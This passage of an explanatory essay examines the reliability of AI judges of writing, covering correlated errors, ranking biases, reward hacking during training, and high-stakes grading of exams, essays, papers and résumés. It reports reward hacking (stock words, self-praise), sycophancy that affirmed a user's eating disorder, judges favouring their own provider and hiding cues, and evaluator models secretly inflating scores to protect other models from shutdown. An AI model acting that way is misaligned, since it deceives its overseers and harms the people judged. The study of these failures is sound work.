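Asking the same judge again removes very little error. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors in repeated votes by the same model on the same items. Ten votes are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes at a correlation of 0.66, and to about one at 0.97.

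Different judges also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. At that correlation, no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. People apparently share fewer errors, which weakens the argument that an AI verdict merely replaces an equally fallible human one.

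Better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models. Among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, it was 0.56. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

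Kohli's items and most of Hossain and colleagues' have a right answer, and the correlation between judges' errors could be higher or lower for questions of taste. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues also measured whether several judges make the same error on one item. But the accuracy of a single judge's average depends on whether its errors on *different* items tend to be in the same direction, and the best test of that is to compare its averages with people's.

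### Averages from real judges

Han and Kim (2026) made this comparison in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, using 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Nine models wrote the replies, and five AI judges compared each pair in both orders. On single verdicts, all five agreed poorly with the voters, with kappas between 0.05 and 0.30. If most of this disagreement were random, averaging should have removed it.

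Two of the cheapest judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each put only two of the 36 pairs of models in a different order from the voters. Han and Kim also counted how many verdicts were needed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably for 23 pairs where one model had won at least 60% of the votes. These two judges needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of those pairs, while human voters needed 50 or more on eight. This is good evidence for the low-stakes argument, because the judges often disagreed with individual voters but still ranked the models almost correctly.

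The other three judges did worse. GPT-6 Luna put 15 of the 36 pairs in a different order from the voters. On 16 of the 23 pairs, it didn't reliably reproduce the voters' preference at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on eight pairs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on six, although both are larger and more expensive than Haiku. Some of these pairs may have been nearly tied in the judge's verdicts, so more data would settle them, but possibly in the opposite order from the voters.

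Without human votes, a developer couldn't have known that Haiku's mistakes would mostly cancel out and Luna's wouldn't. Checking whether several AI judges agree isn't enough to find out either. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same reply, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement may reflect ordinary differences in taste among voters.

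The low-stakes argument therefore works only if a judge's errors are mostly independent, someone notices the ones that aren't, people can undo the effects, and the errors don't always fall on the same people. Christiano's bound is the same whether an average loss of 0.01 per decision means that everybody loses 0.01 or that the same one reader in a hundred loses a full point every time.

### A one-off draft

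These conditions are easiest to meet when one person asks a judge to choose between two drafts. The person can read both, overrule the judge and edit the text before sending it. If the judge chooses badly, the person who asked bears most of the consequences. For a single email, it hardly matters whether the judge's errors are independent.

People seem to check what AI gives them. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude and sorted them into four levels of stakes by whether the results could be undone, who would see them and how much harm they could do. At the lowest level, users substantially reworked the output in 46% of conversations and used it unchanged in 21%. At the highest, the figures were 52% and 13%. These users were working with AI-written text rather than AI verdicts, but overruling a verdict takes even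 less effort than rewriting an email.

Writing isn't always low-stakes. A wedding speech or a job application is hard to take back once somebody has heard or read it. On a scale from 0 (private and fully reversible) to 3 (irreversible or very harmful if wrong), creative content averaged 1.25, compared with 2.14 for legal and financial guidance and 1.06 for academic coursework. An AI model assigned these levels, and the researchers checked its labels against their own on only ten conversations for each attribute, so small differences between the averages mean little.

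A user also sees only the drafts the chatbot offers. If a judge's preferences have already shaped the chatbot, both drafts may be wordy, and choosing carefully between them won't help.

### A public ranking

A few verdicts can decide which model comes first, even in a ranking that averages many. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 human votes from a Chatbot Arena dataset changed the top model. In a version with AI verdicts, it took nine of 49,938. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, and removing a few at random would rarely have changed the result. The top two models must have been almost tied, so a user would lose little by picking either. But being first may matter a great deal to their developers, so the ranking isn't low-stakes for everyone.

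Shared errors are the larger problem. *CyclicJudge* reports that three different models came first on MT-Bench, depending on which of five judges scored the answers. Qwen tied for first when it was the judge and came last by consensus. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that GPT-4 favoured models from its own provider in leaderboard data it had judged. After correction for this and other biases, the ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the original, which means that about one pair of models in ten swapped order. More verdicts from the same judge under the same procedure would not have corrected these biases.

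These errors also hurt the same companies each time. All five of Han and Kim's judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did, and three of the five favoured their own provider's models. Arena (2026) likewise reports that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. A small developer without a widely used judge of its own might be at a slight disadvantage in every comparison.

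Rankings have an advantage over the other uses because people can check and replace them. In July 2026, Arena added automatic scores to its leaderboards for use while human votes on a model accumulate (Arena, 2026). An error in such a score should last only until enough votes arrive, although a new model may get most of its attention before then. Without those votes, a bias like Luna's would go uncorrected.

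### A training reward

Small errors matter most in training, which can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose readers divide evenly between a plain email and a slightly wordier one, but a judge picks the wordier one 52% of the time. In a ranking, this would raise a wordy model's win rate from 50% to 52%. A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts would score the wordier email higher by ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. If the chatbot initially writes both kinds equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.1, training makes the odds of a wordy email e^(0.08/0.1) to 1. 69% of its emails would then be wordy, or 98% if β were 0.02.

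Nobody would notice this length bias from single verdicts, since half of readers agree with each one. A researcher would first have to suspect the bias, then have the judge compare about 2,400 pairs to measure how often it favors one length to within two percentage points. Asking the judge how sure it is probably wouldn't help. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that on prose without a reference answer, every judge tested performed close to chance but was still confident.

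Training may also make the remaining errors harder to see. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that shared training data and processes may make AI errors more alike than people's. The warning is about AI systems doing safety research, and people may be unable to evaluate some of that research. Evaluation is less of a problem for emails, which anyone can read, but a model rewarded by a judge will still tend to keep the faults that the judge misses.

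The errors are only partly reversible. Developers can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, and train a new one. But *k* in Christiano's bound is the number of replies the chatbot writes before the correction, which could be many millions. The possible harm in that time, ρk, can be large even if ρ is small. Some of those replies will also end up in other models' training data, and withdrawing the first model won't remove them.

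The losses also fall unevenly. In the earlier 60/40 example, the same 40 readers go without the warmth they want in every reply. Each loses only a little per email, and even over a year that may be a fairly minor complaint. It would be more serious if every widely used chatbot had learned from judges with the same taste, because switching to a competitor would no longer help.

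## What happened when flawed judgments of tone shaped deployed models?

OpenAI has twice explained publicly how training gave ChatGPT an unintended manner. In April 2025 an update made it flatter its users, and from November 2025 OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI did not blame an AI judge in either case. It traced the goblins to a "reward signal" without saying what computed the scores, and the flattery came partly from human ratings. But training on any scores that are slightly wrong about tone could cause the same problem, including scores from an AI judge.

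### The goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called Nerdy, with instructions to be a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI trained its models for this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy replies. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), that reward also favoured replies that mentioned creatures. Investigators compared replies to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, replies with either word tended to score higher, though OpenAI doesn't report by how much.

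OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies happen to mention a goblin.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the replies it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those replies as examples for the model to imitate.
5. The model becomes still more inclined to mention goblins.

A small bias in the reward may have been enough to start this. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose to 2.75 times its earlier rate. If the penalty weight β were 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 points would multiply the frequency of a rare word by about 2.7. A judge with that bias would choose a reply containing "goblin" over an otherwise equal one only 52.5% of the time, a preference about as slight as the one for wordy emails in the earlier example. OpenAI hasn't published the real values of the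 penalty weight or the bonus.

OpenAI first measured how often its model mentioned goblins partly by luck. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly connected to what the situation calls for, and notes that identifying one takes repeated observations. The increase in goblin mentions didn't seem alarming at the time.

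A few months later, users and staff noticed that GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures much more often, and a second analysis found the connection with the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were nearly 80 times as frequent there as in other replies. During training, mentions had grown by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from replies with the instructions to replies without them.

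Whether a habit spreads seems to depend on the instructions a model is given while learning it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026) trained two small models to imitate replies that always contained the word "goblin". When the training instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the word appeared only 10 to 17 percentage points less often under other instructions. When the training instruction described a playful mentor, the word appeared 62 points less often under other instructions, so the habit was mostly confined to the instruction used in training. This doesn't fit well with OpenAI's explanation, though Zhao and colleagues used imitation instead of rewards, and much smaller models. Perhaps much of the spread came from the reuse of replies in step 4, especially if developers reused them without the Nerdy instructions.

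OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, about four months after first measuring the increase. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

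### The flattering update

Flattery from a model can hurt people. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. It offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

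OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals and that the balance between them shapes the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

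A modest change in the weights can reverse which reply training favors. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the flattering reply ends up 0.14 points behind. At 60% and 40%, it ends up 0.02 points ahead. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, this change in weights raises the share of flattering replies in the trained model from 20% to 55%.

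*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces flattery more generally to raters who prefer replies that agree with them, a preference that training then amplifies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that whether training increases or reduces flattery depends on the bias in the raters' comparisons.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, despite the testers' few subjective impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

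The trial with users was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and so shared much of its standard with the new reward. If people enjoy reading flattery, flattery will score well on both. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The expert testers applied a different standard, the Model Spec, which is OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that this document has a section against sycophancy.

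The case is therefore evidence against human ratings as well as AI ones. A developer who replaced an AI judge with millions of users' thumbs could end up with a worse chatbot. But the only warning before the launch also came from people, a handful of testers with a sense of what the model was supposed to be like. (How much weight such unease deserves is hard to say without knowing how often testers feel it about updates that turn out fine.)

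By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behavioural problems block a release even when users' ratings look good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy. By October 2025 the company had added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes language models as the graders, so AI judges are now part of the safeguard against this kind of failure.

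### Training too hard on an imperfect score

Researchers had measured how this kind of training goes wrong before ChatGPT existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, because they needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a GPT-3 model's replies for a small reward model's score and used the large model to check whether the replies were really improving. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

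One of their two methods was to generate *n* replies and keep the one with the highest score. The gain in true quality followed the formula

R = d(u − vd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here *d* measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the model's ordinary ones, *u* is the initial rate of improvement, and *v* is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that rate as *d* grows. With *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 replies gains 0.83 and the best of 150 gains 1.00, but the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, the other method, followed a similar curve with ln *d* in place of the second *d*.

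This fall probably comes from replies unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer replies were better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. Random errors alone wouldn't produce the fall, because lucky high scores make the true gain smaller than the score suggests but still leave a gain. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. Penalising the GPT-3 model for drifting from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping the training early.

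In these experiments, the large reward model's judgments counted as correct by definition, so the results can't show what happens when raters choose badly, as ChatGPT's users seem to have done. The models are also very old. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

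### Galactic stories and very short replies

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found the same curve in fiction with a recent model. They trained it to write stories for a reward model that had learned from the Reddit votes in LitBench. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate test of creative writing peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and ended at 54.8. By then almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a similar experiment with counselling, where the reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. AI judges graded the tests in both experiments, so human readers might disagree about how much the writing had declined, but counting the repeated words doesn't require a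 judge.

The direction of the drift depends on the scorer. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that a writing model trained with an ordinary reward model learned to append long explanations and praise of its own text, about seven times as long as those from a model trained with a different kind of reward model. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), an AI judge chose the shorter text in 68% of the training pairs, and the trained model's typical reply shrank to 75 characters. Balancing length across the dataset didn't help. Even training on pairs of nearly equal length made the replies shorter, because a casual style tends to go with brevity.

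Training a model on rewards from an AI judge sometimes works well. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) reports excellence rates of 92% to 97% on three measures for a small model trained this way. These results were generally better than those with a trained reward model. They are compatible with the other findings, since true quality also rises at first in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and a small model has a lot of room to improve.

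A rubric can fail even when the judge applies it well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, with a strong AI judge checking its answers against a list of criteria. Three leading models then compared its answers with those it had given before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.1 points and conciseness fell by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, which are much easier to list than the ways an answer can be bloated or misleading. A rubric for the landlord email that gave a point for each courtesy would probably have the same effect.

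### Noticing a habit and getting rid of it

A goblin or an "Okay" looks fine in a single reply, which makes such habits hard to catch. To test ways of detecting them, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted similar habits in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a hidden bonus to an AI judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. The model being trained exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments. In health answers, blessings took hold by about step 68 of training and self-praise by about step 460. The model generally learned features sooner if they already tended to occur in good answers, which suggests that a judge's most plausible biases also spread fastest.

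Monitors that examined each stage of training separately missed three of the six cases. An AI agent that compared early replies with late ones found all six and dated their start to within 20 steps on average. An ordinary benchmark could have missed the problem or even rewarded it. A model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares replies, while a model trained without the bonus scored 8.5. On a strict test of following instructions, the self-praising model scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the other model.

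Automatic checks work well for features that someone anticipated. The model whose typical reply had shrunk to 75 characters failed a length check that the researchers had set beforehand, so they rejected it before any human evaluation. They then changed the training to also reward imitation of the chosen texts, which brought the typical reply back to 213 characters. OpenAI had no such check for flattery, and few people would have thought of one for goblins. This is a weak point in the low-stakes argument, which depends on someone noticing the errors that averaging doesn't remove.

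Correcting the reward model may only replace some bad habits with others. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to their counselling reward model's training data, each contrasting a good reply with one that showed a known bad habit. The model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed (from 78.5% to 78.6%), and training against it produced the same rise and fall, with mostly different habits. They had more success when a language model read samples of the replies every five steps and wrote penalties for new habits. With these penalties, the fiction model ended at 60.5 instead of 54.8. But "Okay" spread just as fast as before until the language model wrote a penalty for it.

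A fault is easiest to repair while it is confined to one version of a model. OpenAI could undo the flattering update in about a day because the previous GPT-4o was still available, whereas goblin references had already entered the training data for the next model. Zhao and colleagues tried to contain a habit from the start by penalising any change in how the model replies without special instructions. With the penalty, one model still mentioned goblins in 61% of replies under the instruction it was trained with, but in only 4.5% under other instructions. Without the penalty, the rate under other instructions was 39%.

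## When does a single verdict matter to the person judged?

A student can fail an exam because of one wrong essay score, and an applicant can lose a job because of one misjudged letter. The low-stakes argument, that good average performance outweighs the small loss from a wrong verdict, does not help these people. The harm from an error depends on who bears it, whether that person can appeal and whether they will face the same judge again.

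### School essays in Texas

Texas uses a computer to grade most written answers in STAAR, its state exams. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated engine scores every answer in English first. Trained people then score at least a quarter of the answers, including unusual ones and those where the engine has low confidence in its score. A person's score always replaces the engine's. The engine learns to score each question from answers that people have already graded, and it must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other. State officials distinguish it from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it doesn't learn from one answer to the next, though a chatbot's underlying model normally doesn't either. Like an AI judge, the engine imitates human verdicts on writing.

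Texas school districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that requests about reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. More than 13,300 of the 2026 scores went up, or about 21% of those reviewed. That share doesn't measure the scoring engine's error rate, because districts tend to send the tests they expect to improve, and a review can raise a score but never lower it. Under that rule, some scores would rise even if the engine and the human reviewer were equally good graders.

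People originally gave 42% of the scores that were later raised, although they grade only about a quarter of written answers. This suggests that much of the problem is ordinary disagreement about writing. It doesn't prove that people grade worse than the engine, because they get the borderline answers.

*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) reports that about 70% of the third-grade tests sent for review across the state in 2025 received higher scores, compared with 28% for all grades. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests Dallas sent, 85% went up, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Random disagreement would not usually produce gaps that large in one grade, so a shared error seems likely, though its cause is unknown.

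The effects on students can be considerable. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 tests received higher scores on review, and seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class, and one could stay in a basketball period. The results had arrived weeks after school ended. STAAR scores also affect schools' public ratings and some teachers' pay.

A group of Texas school districts sued over the computer scoring and lost in July 2025. The court said that rescoring can show whether the computer and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. That is true of a single essay, but the student still needs a decision, and Texas gives the human score priority.

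The appeal is not equally available to everyone. Requests go through the district, and the state's guide *Reporting Events* sets a charge of $50 for each one that doesn't raise the score. At that price, the unsuccessful requests of spring 2026 would have cost districts about $2.6 million. The principal of the Dallas school thought few of its parents, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 themselves. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A small error matters most for these students, and the automatic rescoring doesn't depend on a district's willingness to pay.

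The engine scores a Texas student repeatedly, on reading exams from grades 3 to 8, on exams for two high-school English courses, and on some science and social studies exams. A flaw in its training on one question won't affect the student's next exam, but a bias against the student's way of writing might.

In Massachusetts, a temporary technical fault gave wrong scores to roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). An error rate of 0.2% would hardly matter in a ranking of chatbots, but here it affected individual students in 145 districts.

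### Writers working in a second language

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that agreement varied widely between and within studies. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), a strong open model reached a weighted kappa of about 0.6 with human graders. The models graded mechanics strictly. One possible reason is that human graders adjust their expectations when they know something about the writer, while a model without that information may grade against the standard of an ideal native speaker.

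A larger test, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), compared writers with 11 different first languages. Gayed trained the open model Gemma 3 on 480 graded essays and had it score 12,100 others, 1,100 per language, from TOEFL, an English test that many universities use for admission. The essays date from 2006 and 2007, so no one's admission depended on the experiment. Trained raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model chose the same band for 77.8% of the essays (kappa 0.70) and was two bands off on only two essays.

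The model's errors favored some language groups over others. Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band, the model scored those by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a scale up to 5, than those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. That is enough to change many people's results. The model moved 44% of the East Asian group's high-band essays down to medium, compared with 21% of the European group's. It moved up 34% of the East Asian group's low-band essays, compared with 52% of the European group's.

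The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them, but the model underrated one group and overrated the other. Gayed suggests that the model may be reacting to traces of a first language that shouldn't affect the score, or that the European writers may really be better than the East Asian writers in the same band. Each band covers a range of scores, so it would hide that difference.

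The published figures fit the second explanation well. German speakers had the largest share of essays in the high band (61%) and got the most generous scores from the model relative to their band. Japanese speakers had the smallest share (17%) and tied with Korean speakers for the harshest scores. Across all 11 languages, the rank correlation between a group's share of high-band essays and how generously the model scored it is about 0.96. A group with many strong writers will probably have stronger writers within each band too. But a judge that over-penalised the typical mistakes of weaker groups could produce the same order. The raters' original scores could settle the question, but the public data include only the bands.

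If the model is biased, for example against writers with a particular first language, a second attempt at the test won't help much because the same bias will affect the next score. A second attempt is more useful after a bad day or an unlucky topic, which usually won't recur.

### Peer review

Researchers depend on verdicts about their writing too, because reviewers' scores help decide which papers a conference accepts. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The conference had rejected 100 of the papers, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, a distinction that fewer than 2% of submissions receive. These are the median ratings out of 10:

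| Decision | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Talk | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished talks from posters. The human reviewers did, but their ratings had helped to determine those decisions, so the comparison favours them. Gemini was much more lenient than the other models or the human reviewers, and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, the rating for a good paper that should be accepted. With a fixed pass mark of 6, a typical rejected paper would pass with Gemini and fail with the other two.

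The written criticisms overlapped, but those from the models were more often about missing comparisons with existing methods, and those from people were more often about computing costs. Authors who revised their papers to address an AI review might therefore fix different problems than they would after a human review.

Conferences have tried using AI to help reviewers. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system flagged vague or unprofessional comments and suggested improvements to the reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the trial covered more than 20,000 reviews and that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews.

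In 2026, the AAAI conference gave authors complete AI reviews alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system wrote all of them in under 24 hours. In an optional survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. These answers suggest that AI reviews are useful as comments, but a reviewer can give helpful comments and still misjudge whether a paper should be accepted. In another survey, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

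A wrong rejection harms authors, but they can often reply to reviewers and submit the paper elsewhere. A 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference showed that whether a paper is accepted depends heavily on which human reviewers read it. This is unfair to authors, but it gives a rejected paper a real chance with different reviewers. If every conference relied on the same model, the paper would probably meet the same objections each time.

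### Job applications

An AI model that screens job applicants may favour résumés it wrote. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested this with 2,245 human-written résumés, collected before generative AI was in wide use. Models compared résumés they had written with otherwise equivalent ones by people or other models. The paper reports that self-preference can distort evaluations in favour of applicants who use the same model as the employer.

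An AI judge's moderate preference for its own style can change who makes a shortlist. Suppose an employer uses a model to shortlist 20 of 100 applicants. Fifty had the same model write their résumés, and 50 equally qualified applicants wrote their own. A neutral judge would pick about ten from each group. If the model chose its own style in 64% of equal pairs, and its scores followed a bell curve, it would pick about 13 from the first group and seven from the second.

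The rejected applicants would have little chance of discovering this. They don't see the other résumés, usually don't know which model read theirs, and often get no reason for the rejection. They rarely have anything like the Texas rescore. An employer wouldn't notice the mistake either, because the people on the shortlist are qualified and nobody interviews the rest.

### Ten graders or ten copies of one

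People usually apply for more than one job, so it matters whether different employers make the same mistakes. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use copies of one judge that gives the same verdict every time, they all reject the same 10% of good applicants. In both cases, a good applicant receives one wrong rejection on average, so testing each employer's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference.

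| Who judges the ten applications | Good applicants rejected by all ten, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Ten independent graders | 0 |
| Ten different models with correlated errors | about 56 |
| Nine copies of one judge and one independent grader | 100 |
| Ten copies of one judge | 1,000 |

The second row assumes that the models' errors have a correlation of 0.39, which Kohli measured on a logic task, and that they follow a beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated yes-or-no errors. The correlation could be quite different for résumés. But if it is anywhere near that high, using models from ten different companies still leaves some good applicants with no offers. Having one independent grader among the ten cuts the number of good applicants with no offers from 1,000 to 100.

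One advantage of sharing a judge is that fewer good applicants are ever wrongly rejected. With ten independent graders, 65% of good applicants receive at least one wrong rejection, compared with 10% when all ten graders are copies. Spreading rejections across more applicants reduces the total harm only because some rejections do more harm than others. Someone who needs one job loses little from the first rejection and a great deal from the tenth. Human recruiters can also share prejudices, so they aren't fully independent.

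The example also assumes that the judge would repeat its error on the applicant's other letters. If one awkward sentence caused the error, the applicant could avoid it by writing a new letter. But a preference about tone, or about traces of the applicant's first language, would affect every letter they write.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies some of these uses as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. *Annex III* of the Act includes systems that decide admission to education, evaluate learning outcomes, filter job applications or evaluate candidates, but it doesn't mention peer review. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, a system that proposes grades for work counting towards a final mark is high-risk, but a language app that people choose to use and that leads to no certificate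 is not.

These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set that date partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep an old screening system outside the rules as long as it didn't significantly change its design.

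People affected by such systems can complain to a regulator and obtain an explanation of an individual decision, according to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, but the right to an explanation covers systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. The right also gives people less than Texas students get, because it doesn't require anyone to reread the essay.

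## Would a deliberate bias in an AI judge of style be noticed?

The errors described so far were unintended, but an AI judge could also favour certain texts because someone trained or instructed it to, or because it has aims of its own. A company that sells both a popular judge and the chatbots that judge ranks would have an obvious motive to bias its verdicts. As for a model's own aims, Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes experiments in which models acting as evaluators inflated other models' scores to keep them from being shut down.

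A deliberate bias, like an unintended preference for length, would show only as a pattern across many verdicts, because plenty of readers would agree with any single verdict.

Reading the judge's explanations probably won't reveal a deliberate bias either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant cues to comparisons, such as a text's supposed source. Verdicts on creative writing shifted a lot, and the judges almost never mentioned the cues.

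### How many verdicts an audit needs

Suppose readers divide evenly between plain and wordy emails, and someone has tilted a judge to pick the wordy one 52% of the time. The standard formula, given in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, for the number of verdicts needed to detect this is

N = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is a fair judge's rate (0.50) and p₁ is the tilted judge's (0.52). Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly flagging a fair judge to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a tilted one. The numerator is 1.40. Dividing it by 0.02 gives 70, which squared is 4,900.

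| How often the judge picks the favoured style | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
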